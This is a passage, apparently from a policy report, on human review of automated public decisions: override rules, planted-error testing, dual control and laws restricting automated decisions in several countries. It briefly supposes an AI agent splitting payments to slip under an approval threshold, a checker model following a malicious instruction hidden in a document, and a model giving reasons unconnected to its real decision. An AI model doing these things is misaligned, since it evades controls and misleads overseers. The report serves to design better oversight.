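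Aged Care Insite reported that the government then moved to shut down debate on the bill, which had stalled by August. Instead of an override, the government introduced a procedure for assessors to refer doubtful results to the department. Assessors can also correct the information they entered, but the algorithm still decides the funding.

The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It recommended a law letting assessors substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department merely noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower procedure for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent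 review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. A Senate committee has since called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The department can argue that aged-care money is limited, and it wants people with similar needs to receive similar support wherever they live. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) describes the bill's override as a remedy for results that understate someone's needs. If assessors used it only to raise people's level of support, the government would have to spend more or make other people wait longer. More than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June.

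The Ombudsman also found that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

Even so, a flat ban on overriding is hard to defend, because it discards what the assessor learned from meeting the person. The department could allow overrides in both directions, require a written reason for each, and have experienced assessors decide a sample of the same cases again without seeing the system's result or the first assessor's decision. This would show whether the overrides were better than the results they replaced, which the department can't learn under the present ban.

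### What makes review real

Reviewers who see a recommended refusal first tend to look for reasons to agree with it. An office can instead show them the claim and ask for a provisional decision before it reveals the recommendation. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants in which several designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that asks its staff which design they prefer may choose a less effective one.

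Reviewers who decide a case before seeing the system's output take nearly as long as they would without the software. An office that doesn't have time to do this for every case could require it for the actions that do the most harm, such as suspending a payment, and for a random sample of the rest.

The office can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Experienced staff prepare false recommendations, such as a refusal that overlooks a payslip on file, and the system mixes them in with the real ones. If reviewers catch 20 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about seven points. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to scans of real bags.

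Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to keep looking. Someone who has just read 300 correct recommendations is unlikely to expect the next one to be wrong. The planted errors must resemble those the system makes, and if a reviewer approves one, the software must stop it before a letter goes out. If managers punish reviewers for each missed error, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, so the office should also count the correct recommendations they reject.

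None of this helps if reviewers have no time. An office where one official signs 400 refusals a day would need nine or ten officials to read the files carefully. If it can't hire them, it could send only the cases with the most at stake for review.

Reviewers also need the power to change the result, and an employer that accepts their changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, a report on a family's visa case, urges agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to check it when someone raises a serious question. An agency could act on this by making an override as quick as an approval, or by asking for a written reason for both.

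### California's corroboration rule

California has put part of this into law for its workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), it covers public and private employers, but only when they discipline or dismiss staff. It would protect a clerk in a Californian benefits office, but not the people whose claims the clerk handles.

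From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss the employee based on the flag.

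Under this law, a Californian reviewer has to find support for the system's output before the employer can act on it. If the reviewer finds nothing either way, the employee keeps the job. In ordinary approval, a refusal goes ahead unless the official who signs it finds something wrong with it.

However, the law does not require the support to be independent. The reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. A reviewer who looks only at the timecards will confirm that the employee was absent and never learn about the leave. A public body that adapted the rule for benefits could close this gap by requiring at least one source that the system had not used, which might take only a phone call to the claimant.

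The law also does not define "primarily relies", which causes the same difficulty as "principal basis" in the American federal memorandum. An employer could avoid the duty by claiming that a supervisor's opinion counted for more than the system's score. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors will enforce the law, so they may have to judge such claims.

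## Dual control

If one reviewer misses an error, a second may still catch it. Armed forces and banks relied on dual control long before anyone applied it to AI, partly to guard against deliberate wrongdoing by one person.

### From missile crews to payment clerks

The best-known example of dual control comes from nuclear weapons. In American missile silos, two officers had to turn separate keys at almost the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. An officer who was deranged, bribed or mistaken could not launch a missile alone. Banks also use dual control for large transfers. One clerk enters the payment and another releases it. The second clerk may notice an extra zero, and the first would struggle to divert the money.

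Computer security borrowed the practice. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the American standards institute NIST, includes a control called dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve chosen commands before they run. The version that the security company Tenable reproduces in *Dual Authorization* lists moving or deleting audit records as one use. This prevents an administrator who has misused the system from erasing the evidence alone.

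Dual control addresses both honest error and abuse by an insider. To catch an error, the second person has to examine the evidence and know what a mistake looks like, and to stop abuse, they also have to be someone the first person can't pressure or bribe. A trainee may spot a mistyped bank account number but say nothing when their manager's brother appears on the payment list.

### The same check or different duties

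Suppose the benefits office's system proposes to recover $3,000 from a claimant. Two officials could each read the payslips and confirm the overpayment. Or one official could decide whether the claimant owes the money, while another controls the account that receives it.

The second arrangement is separation of duties. NIST's catalogue lists it as a separate control and gives the example that staff who manage access to a system should not also manage its audit functions. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, is based on the principle that two people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. An agency too small to divide the work must compensate with measures such as extra auditing.

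Separating duties makes it harder to invent a debt and pocket the money, but it does little about a misread payslip, because only one official reads the payslips. The same gap can appear when two specialists approve a change to the rules. If a lawyer checks the change against the statute and a programmer checks the code, each kind of error still gets only one check. Checking the legal point twice would require a second lawyer, or a programmer who can read the statute.

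The system that proposed the recovery doesn't count as one of the two controllers. If the system proposes a recovery and one official signs it, that is ordinary prior approval, even if the log lists two "approvals".

### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act requires dual control for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The provider must build this safeguard into the system or specify how its users should carry it out.

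The Act's preamble explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person. It also makes the rule easy to follow. According to *Recital 73*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage, the two people may work for the same organization, one of them may be the operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. An operator could therefore show a colleague the match, say that it looks right and ask the colleague to click "confirm". The log would then show two confirmations even though only one person had really judged the match. To keep the checks separate, the software could show each person the images without the other's answer.

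More importantly, the two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The requirement that two officers confirm a live police match is therefore only a default, which a legislature can remove.

A police force can't exempt itself, because only a law can grant the exemption. But the Article sets no test for what is disproportionate. A country might reasonably let an officer act alone on a match when police are searching for an abducted child and no colleague is available. The argument for an exemption is much weaker for footage that is already a week old, because a second officer can check it the next day.

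If a country used the exemption in full, the rule would apply only outside those four fields. A public hospital using cameras to find a missing patient would need two people to confirm a match, assuming other laws allowed the search, while the police might need only one. Police still could not base an adverse decision solely on a live match, and a person would still have to be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system. One officer can satisfy those requirements, which is worrying given how readily London's officers accepted false matches.

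The rule also does not apply until 2 December 2027, like the other rules for Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), refers to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

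Some public systems have later deadlines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, under a transitional rule for systems already in service. Components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and asylum, have until 31 December 2030.

The Act's two-person rule covers biometric identification only. It does not require two officials to agree before a program stops someone's income support.

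### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of errors, and do so independently, both will miss the same error *m*² of the time. If each misses 30%, one reviewer alone lets through 30 of every 100 wrong actions, and the two together let through nine.

Reviewers' misses are seldom independent, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Two officials who read only the same incomplete summary, for instance, will both miss whatever it leaves out. The correlation *r* measures this overlap. It is 0 when one reviewer's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is then

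m² + r × m(1 − m)

With *m* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, more than twice the 9% for independent reviewers.

A second reviewer can also block sound actions by mistake. If either reviewer can veto and each independently blocks 5% of sound actions, 9.75% are blocked in total (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). The table assumes that reviewers' mistakes are equally correlated for wrongful blocks and wrongful approvals.

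| Arrangement | Wrong actions let through | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, independent | 9% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 0.5 | 19.5% | About 7.4% |
| Two reviewers who always agree | 30% | 5% |

In the rent subsidy example, the system proposed 10,000 refusals, of which 500 were wrong. One reviewer with these error rates blocks 350 of the wrong refusals, and a second, independent reviewer blocks another 105. But the second reviewer also blocks about 450 more correct refusals. The office loses some time if blocked cases go to a third official, but if they automatically become grants, it pays subsidies to hundreds more people who don't qualify.

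The share of all errors that the first reviewer misses and the second catches is *m* minus the joint miss rate, or *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.5, the office pays the second reviewer the same salary for half the protection an independent reviewer would give.

An office can estimate the correlation by giving both reviewers the same planted errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 60 of 200 errors. If their misses are independent, they should both miss about 18 of them. If they both miss 39, the correlation is 0.5, and the office should ask what the reviewers have in common. They may be relying on the same summary or have had the same training, or one may be copying the other.

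The formula also treats *m* as fixed, although people may read less carefully when they know a colleague will check too. If each reviewer's miss rate rises from 30% to 50% and the correlation is 0.5, both will miss 37.5% of errors, more than the 30% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

### What hospitals found

Hospitals have used dual control for decades. For certain medicines, such as insulin or chemotherapy, one nurse prepares the dose and another checks it before the patient receives it. Hospitals offer better evidence on dual control than government offices do, because researchers can watch the nurses and compare each dose with the patient's record.

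The evidence is still thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checks or how often nurses did them. They rated only three as good quality, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients.

One of the good studies covered 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. Nurses double-checked 81% of them, and the odds of an error were less than half as high for those doses as for the rest. The study was observational, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

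Another study randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to use single or double checks while treating a simulated patient, with two errors planted. With a single check, 9% of nurses noticed a wrong dose, compared with 33% under a double check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. These gains are larger than a second independent check alone would produce, since two nurses who each catch 9% of dose errors should together catch about 17%. The double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group a sedative, so nurses may have taken more care with the insulin. The groups were also small enough for chance to explain part of the difference.

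The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. It relied partly on staff reporting their own errors, which usually misses many of them.

The most useful study for a public office examines how nurses carry out a double-checking rule in practice. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these.

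| What the nurses did when a double check was required | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after one nurse had told the other what to expect | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Did an incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always complied with the policy, but the second nurse had almost always heard the answer before checking. Under those conditions, the researchers found no significant reduction in errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

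When policy let nurses decide which doses to double-check, they checked about a quarter of them, and those doses had fewer and less serious errors. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows where to look. The doses they chose might also have differed in some other way. Even so, a benefits office could, at little expense, let officials request a second opinion on any case that bothers them.

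Double-checking is even harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error without noticing it.

Koyama and colleagues suggest that double checks fail because the task becomes automatic, each person relies on the other, and junior nurses hesitate to correct senior ones. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, adds interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Similar problems could arise in a benefits office.

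The comparison is limited because a nurse matches a label against an order in a few minutes, whereas an official may have to judge whether someone's illness prevents them from working. Two careful officials can disagree about that without either making a slip. The hospital evidence is therefore most relevant to factual checks, such as whether a bank account or a face matches. It also provides little information about independent checks, because Westbrook and colleagues observed only 36 of them where checks were required. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends using independent checks judiciously.

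### When two officials share a bribe

The evidence on abuse by insiders comes from laboratory games. In one of them, reported in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants played clients and officials for real money. A client could offer an official a payment, and an official who accepted could then do the client a favour. The favour gained the client 16 units, cost the official four and took 24 from outsiders. Each group played ten rounds together.

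In some groups, two officials decided jointly, and either could block the deal. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, then had a minute to exchange messages. If they still disagreed, the honest option took effect.

In Schikora's study, corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% of the time with two, even though the client had to win over both. When the two officials had to split the payment, the rate was still 42%. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at working out how to profit from a lasting relationship with the client, and that this reasoning outweighed their concern for the people the corruption harmed.

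Schikora's experiment does not show that a second signature generally doubles corruption. Participants earned about €14 each on average, and nobody risked a job or prison. Those playing officials also kept the same partner and could talk before the final decision, so the experiment tested joint deliberation more than separate confirmation. Officials who don't know who will review their work would find it harder to collude. NIST recommends considering rotation for this reason, though the experiment did not test it.

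Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied dual control to the people offering bribes, so that a bribe required two people. This made no difference when participants played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Together, the experiments give no reason to assume that the second person a rule requires will be honest. An office that uses dual control against corruption should choose the pairs itself, change them often and audit what they approve.

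### Where a second person is worth the cost

The cost test for prior approval also works for a second reviewer, with one change. The office should count only the errors that the second person stops and the first does not. A second reviewer is worth having when

p × m(1 − m)(1 − r) × H > c

Here *p* is again the chance that the action is wrong, *H* the harm it would do, and *c* the cost of the extra review. The figures below are invented. As in the earlier example, each reviewer catches 40% of errors, so *m* is 60%.

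| Action | p | H | Gain if independent | Gain if r = 0.5 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one rent subsidy | 5% | $2,000 | $24 | $12 | $20 |
| Send a large payment to a new account | 1% | $200,000 | $480 | $240 | $100 |
| Suspend 5,000 payments at once | 5% | $2,500,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| Change a rule that could cause 1,000 wrong refusals | 5% | $2,000,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 |

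Whether dual control is worthwhile for a single refusal depends on whether the reviewers are independent, and in a busy office they probably aren't. Spending the money on more time for the first reviewer would usually do more good. Dual control is easily justified for the other three actions, even if the reviewers' errors are correlated, because these actions are rare enough for two people to study properly and the harm from one mistake far outweighs the time they spend.

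The calculations leave out deliberate abuse, which is another reason to use dual control wherever an official could profit. A clerk gains little by wrongly refusing a stranger's claim, but could gain a great deal by changing the account number on a supplier's invoice. The calculations also put no monetary value on the loss of a home, so an office might reasonably require two people to approve an eviction even if the result came out slightly against dual control.

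*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, offers weak evidence against reserving dual control for the gravest actions. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. If checking more drugs explained this difference, units with no double check should also have reported frequent errors more often, but they did not differ clearly from units that checked everything. Units with many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or units with targeted checks may report errors more honestly.

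If two people must approve any payment above $10,000, a dishonest clerk can get around this by sending five payments of $9,000, and an AI agent might split a payment the same way just to finish its task. The office should add up related payments before applying the threshold. It should also count related suspensions together, since 5,000 separate suspensions do as much damage as one batch of 5,000.

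Dual control should also be limited to starting or restarting an action, so that one person can stop it. NIST advises organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response. In the benefits office, any authorised official should be able to halt a faulty run of suspensions alone, but restarting it should require two officials.

### A second AI system as a controller

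A second AI system cannot replace the second official where the rules require two people. The AI Act specifies "natural persons", and NIST's control requires two authorised individuals. Elsewhere, an office may be tempted to use an AI system because finding a second official is expensive. The system could check every case in seconds, and its checks would not be affected by fatigue or fear of a superior. Before using one, the office has to consider which threat it is guarding against.

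How well dual control catches honest errors depends largely on whether the two checkers tend to make the same mistakes. A second copy of the same model, even with different instructions, is likely to misread the same payslip. NIST has a stricter standard elsewhere in its catalogue, for filters that inspect data passing between secure systems. Two filters count as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries, for example from different vendors, and run as separate processes.

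That standard is a good start but isn't enough for AI. Models from two companies may have learned from much of the same text and so make the same mistakes about benefits law. They may also read the same incomplete file or follow the same malicious instruction hidden in a document. A simple program that rejects any payment above the statutory maximum might add more protection than a second advanced model, because it fails in different ways. The office can test this by planting errors, as it would with two officials.

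Even a highly correlated AI check can be worthwhile because it costs so little. When a rent subsidy was refused, a second official's time cost more than it saved. Suppose an AI checker also misses 60% of errors, and its misses have a correlation of 0.8 with the official's. If the official corrects every real error it flags, the checker still prevents $4.80 of harm per refusal. It might also wrongly flag 5% of sound refusals, and reviewing those again at $20 each would add about 95 cents per case. The office would still save money, provided the checker can only return cases to a person and never approve them. As with any recommendation, the official should decide before seeing the checker's result.

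An AI controller is much weaker against abuse. It can't take a bribe, but whoever controls its settings may be able to make it approve anything. A dishonest administrator who manages both the payment system and the AI controller can defeat both controls alone, which is what dual control exists to prevent. At a minimum, different people would have to manage the two systems, and two people would have to sign off on any change to the AI controller.

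An AI system also cannot be punished for approving a fraudulent payment, whereas a human controller who does so may be dismissed or prosecuted, and can be questioned under oath about what they knew. These risks give the controller a reason to refuse and deter colleagues from asking for improper approval. Adding a second model's approval doesn't make another person accountable, so the office still needs two accountable people to approve a large payment or a change to everyone's entitlement.

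## Laws that forbid deciding without a human

A benefits office can often choose whether one or two officials must confirm a suspension, but many countries forbid leaving some decisions to software, however accurate it is. European data protection law generally bars significant automated decisions, with exceptions. In Germany, Finland and South Korea, the rules depend instead on whether the decision involves discretion. The EU's AI Act bans a handful of practices completely, even if a human approves them.

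### A general ban with exceptions

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the general ban on deciding without a human to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A European directive widened the idea in 1995, and since 2018 the ban has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

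Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person.

Even the first element can be unclear. *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) asks lawyers from several countries about an invented dispute. A restaurant owner applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus, and the website blocks her form and tells her she is not eligible. The Austrian contributor treats the block as a formal refusal, which the owner can challenge in court. The German contributors are less certain, because the message could be read as mere information, and the owner can formally object only to a binding decision. An office that lets its website turn people away may therefore leave them unsure what they can appeal against.

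Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities narrowed the loophole this wording leaves by issuing guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful. An official who signs every refusal without reading it does not take the decision outside Article 22.

The third element is usually simple for public bodies. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect because it changes someone's legal position, while sending an appointment reminder does not. Granting a benefit also changes that position, so the Article does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions.

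A solely automated decision is nevertheless allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if the person gives explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefits office can rarely use the first two, because it has no contract with claimants and, according to the GDPR's preamble, people are unlikely to be able to consent freely when a public authority holds the power. For public bodies, Article 22 is therefore mainly a requirement that lawmakers openly authorise automation and include suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, must meet a stricter test of explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

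EU institutions have a nearly identical rule. The contributor on EU law in Zußner and Wang concludes that an EU body could not lawfully have blocked the bonus application, because the restaurant owner had not consented and no EU law authorised a fully automated refusal.

People also have a right to know how the system reached its result. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo explains that an organisation claiming a trade secret must put the claim before a court or regulator and cannot simply refuse to answer. A benefits office would struggle to refuse an explanation just because its software supplier wants to keep the method private.

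### When a score counts as the decision

Many systems produce a number and leave the final decision to someone else. The EU's highest court considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA provided her credit score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline. It argued that it made no decisions because the lender chose whether to lend.

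The court disagreed, holding that a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell the loan applicant how it had calculated her score, and the lender could not have told her because it did not know. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which matters to benefit claimants because many of them have never heard of the GDPR.

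The same reasoning could apply when a central fraud unit scores claims and a local office decides them. An official's name on the refusal would not be enough if the office nearly always followed the score. But the judgment sets no percentage, and a low override rate alone doesn't prove that the office relied on the score.

An office could get better evidence by comparing claims just on either side of the cutoff. Suppose the fraud unit flags any claim that scores 70 or more. Claims scoring 69 and 70 should be much alike, so officials who read the files carefully would refuse similar shares of both. If they refuse 6% of the claims at 69 and 81% of those at 70, they are mostly following the flag. The comparison would not work if something else also changed at 70, for example because a legal threshold fell there.

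### Britain's looser rule and the EU's proposal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since reversed its default rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision uses sensitive data.

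The safeguards include telling the person about the decision, letting them comment on it and contest it, and giving them access to a human. Most of these help only after the program has decided. The European rule bars an office without legal authority from issuing the refusal, while the British rule lets the office issue it and leaves the claimant to ask for a human. Claimants who are ill, or who assume the computer is right, may never do so.

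The exception for sensitive data covers much of a benefits office's work, because disability and sickness claims depend on medical evidence. The British rule stays close to the European one for those claims, so the change matters more for claims that depend on rent or wages.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of the circumstances in which such decisions are allowed. The list would keep the same three grounds, but a company could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal was in a separate package from the AI amendments that the EU adopted in 2026. In October 2026, Rijo still described the existing restriction as the law, and wrote that the Commission had "tried to change" how it is read. The rewording would affect public bodies less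 than lenders or employers, because the ground public bodies use, authorisation by law, would remain.

### Rules that turn on discretion

If legislators can authorise automated decisions, they need some principle for choosing which ones. Several countries have chosen discretion.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". In German law, discretion means a choice between outcomes, such as whether to fine a shopkeeper or warn them. A margin of assessment covers the few judgments that courts will not fully review, such as the grading of an exam.

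Under Finnish rules in force since May 2023, an authority may automate a matter if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration. If some parts do, an official must assess them before the authority automates the rest. People must write the processing rules in advance, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from data.

Article 20 of South Korea's 2021 General Act on Public Administration allows fully automated decisions, expressly including those made with AI, where a statute provides for them. It does not allow them for discretionary decisions.

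France's limit depends mainly on the type of software used. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews the constitutionality of statutes, upheld a law that widened the use of algorithms in administrative decisions, on the condition that the authority control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

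| Law | What software may decide alone | May the software have learned from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Decisions that a legal provision opens to automation, with no discretion or margin of assessment | Not addressed |
| Finland, 2023 rules | Matters with nothing left that needs case-by-case consideration | No, because people must write the rules in advance |
| South Korea, Article 20 | Non-discretionary decisions that a statute opens to automation | Yes |
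| France, 2018 ruling | Decisions whose reasoning the authority can explain in detail | Only if the authority can explain it and approves any change |

A model trained once and then frozen does not revise its own rules, so it meets that part of the French ruling, but the authority using it may still breach the duty to explain. According to the French contributor to Zußner and Wang, machine learning that cannot be explained may be used only to support a human decision. French authorities must also tell people when a decision is based on an algorithm, and since July 2020 a decision without that notice has been void.

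An Estonian case shows how people might enforce a ban on automating discretionary decisions. Opponents of logging permits, backed by a campaign group, argued in court that AI had decided the applications, which Estonian law does not permit where there is room for discretion. The court rejected that argument because the forestry authority had used ordinary electronic tools that left its staff free to decide. The court added that an authority remains responsible for its decision even if a computer proposed it.

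### Why discretion, and whether language models change the answer

The argument for a discretion test is that people can write down a rule and check whether software follows it. If a payment goes to everyone over 18, a tester can enter applicants born a day before and a day after the cutoff and see who gets paid. A judge can repeat the calculation years later. The EU contributor to Zußner and Wang makes a similar point about the restaurant bonus. If the criteria are precise and the program applies fixed rules, a court can see which requirement the program treated as unmet, and might order payment instead of sending the case back.

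A judgment is harder to write down as a set of rules. Suppose a statute lets the office waive a debt "in special circumstances". A programmer could list 12 circumstances, such as a death in the family or a house fire, but the software would then refuse a waiver in any other. The legislature chose an open phrase so that someone could consider those other cases, and it never approved a closed list.

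This argument was easier to make when government software could only follow fixed rules. A language model can read a claimant's letter about an unusual hardship, compare it with past decisions and write a reasoned answer. It may also be more consistent than officials, who disagree about vague standards. If two experienced officials agree with each other in 80% of waiver cases, and the model agrees with each of them just as often, the claim that software can't apply the standard looks weak.

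A model can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it decided. Testers can check for this by changing a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the claimant's spelling, and seeing whether the result changes. Officials also give reasons after the fact, but a tribunal can question them. A model may also repeat the same error everywhere it is used, such as rejecting claims based on a particular kind of hardship.

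Better software also cannot settle who has the authority to decide. When a statute leaves a choice open, someone has to decide what the public interest requires in that case and defend the choice afterwards. A legislature could give that job to a model, but it should do so explicitly, because high agreement with past officials shows only that the model can imitate them.

The discretion test also ignores how much harm a decision does, because it considers only how much judgment the decision needs. A rule that stops someone's income the day after a missed deadline leaves no discretion, so the test lets software apply it even if the letter about the deadline went to an old address.

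### Australia lets computers make evaluative judgments

Australia has moved the other way in its disability insurance scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill mentioned at the start of the report passed Parliament on 19 August 2026 and became law with Royal Assent the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*.

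Besides discretion, the bill's definition of an "evaluative determination" covered making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind, iTnews reported in July. State of mind matters because Australian statutes often let an official act only if "satisfied" that something is true. In 2018 the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office, which a taxpayer had taken as a promise to waive interest, was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. A law that lets software make such findings removes the doubt about whether they count as decisions.

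It also drops the distinction that Germany and Finland make. The scheme pays for support that is "reasonable and necessary", and two careful planners can disagree about whether that includes a second weekly therapy session. A power to automate evaluative determinations could cover that question. Ed Santow had warned that such decisions would be harder to review, and he wanted much stronger safeguards against unlawful ones.

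The safeguards may have improved before the final vote. On 1 July, the House of Representatives agreed to amendments partly meant to strengthen protections for participants, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government announced final changes in August. The definition that iTnews reported may therefore differ from the one in the Act.

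Australian politicians have not settled on one approach. The Senate had voted seven weeks earlier to let aged-care assessors use their own judgment again. Kate Chaney's private bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, subject to exceptions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would apply to automation that other laws authorise, so it could restrain the disability scheme if it passed.

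### New Zealand's broad power and narrow promise

New Zealand's law on benefit decisions went through Parliament so fast that reports disagree about what stage it reached. On the morning of 29 May 2026, Menéndez March (2026) wrote in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* that the bill would have its first reading that day. By the evening it had passed its third reading. The government had used urgency, a procedure that lets Parliament skip the usual committee scrutiny. The bill became an Act when the Governor-General signed it on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

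Accounts of what it covers also conflict. In a release from the New Zealand Government (2026), the social development minister, Louise Upston, promised to automate only straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion". Menéndez March, the Green Party's spokesperson, warned that the power would cover "any and all decisions on benefits". The accounts differ because Upston was describing how the ministry plans to use the power, while Menéndez March was describing how much it allows.

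The text supports his reading. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced to Parliament and published by New Zealand Legislation, allows the Ministry of Social Development to approve an automated system to "make any decision" or "exercise any power" under any legislation it administers. The power also covers assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation. The bill repeals an older provision that limited automation to certain subjects, and does not replace it with a discretion test. Its explanatory note cites discretionary powers in the existing Act as a reason wider automation needed a change in the law.

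The limit on discretion therefore comes from policy. The Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* allows for automating discretionary decisions. Staff must first identify any legal risk, and the manager accountable for the process must then remove, reduce or accept it, so a manager could comply by accepting the risk. The ministry can also rewrite the standard without going back to Parliament, although the bill required it to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission and to cover topics such as bias and human oversight.

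The standard does help claimants after the decision, because a person must carry out any review and must be able to correct the result and consider facts the program didn't use. If staff can't sufficiently reduce a program's bias, they must add substantial human involvement to the process.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) records that the Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about such a general power. It also gives expected savings of NZ$158 million over five years from the wider automation package and an earlier law on benefit reviews combined. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry has ruled out generative AI, but the clause as introduced does not exclude it.

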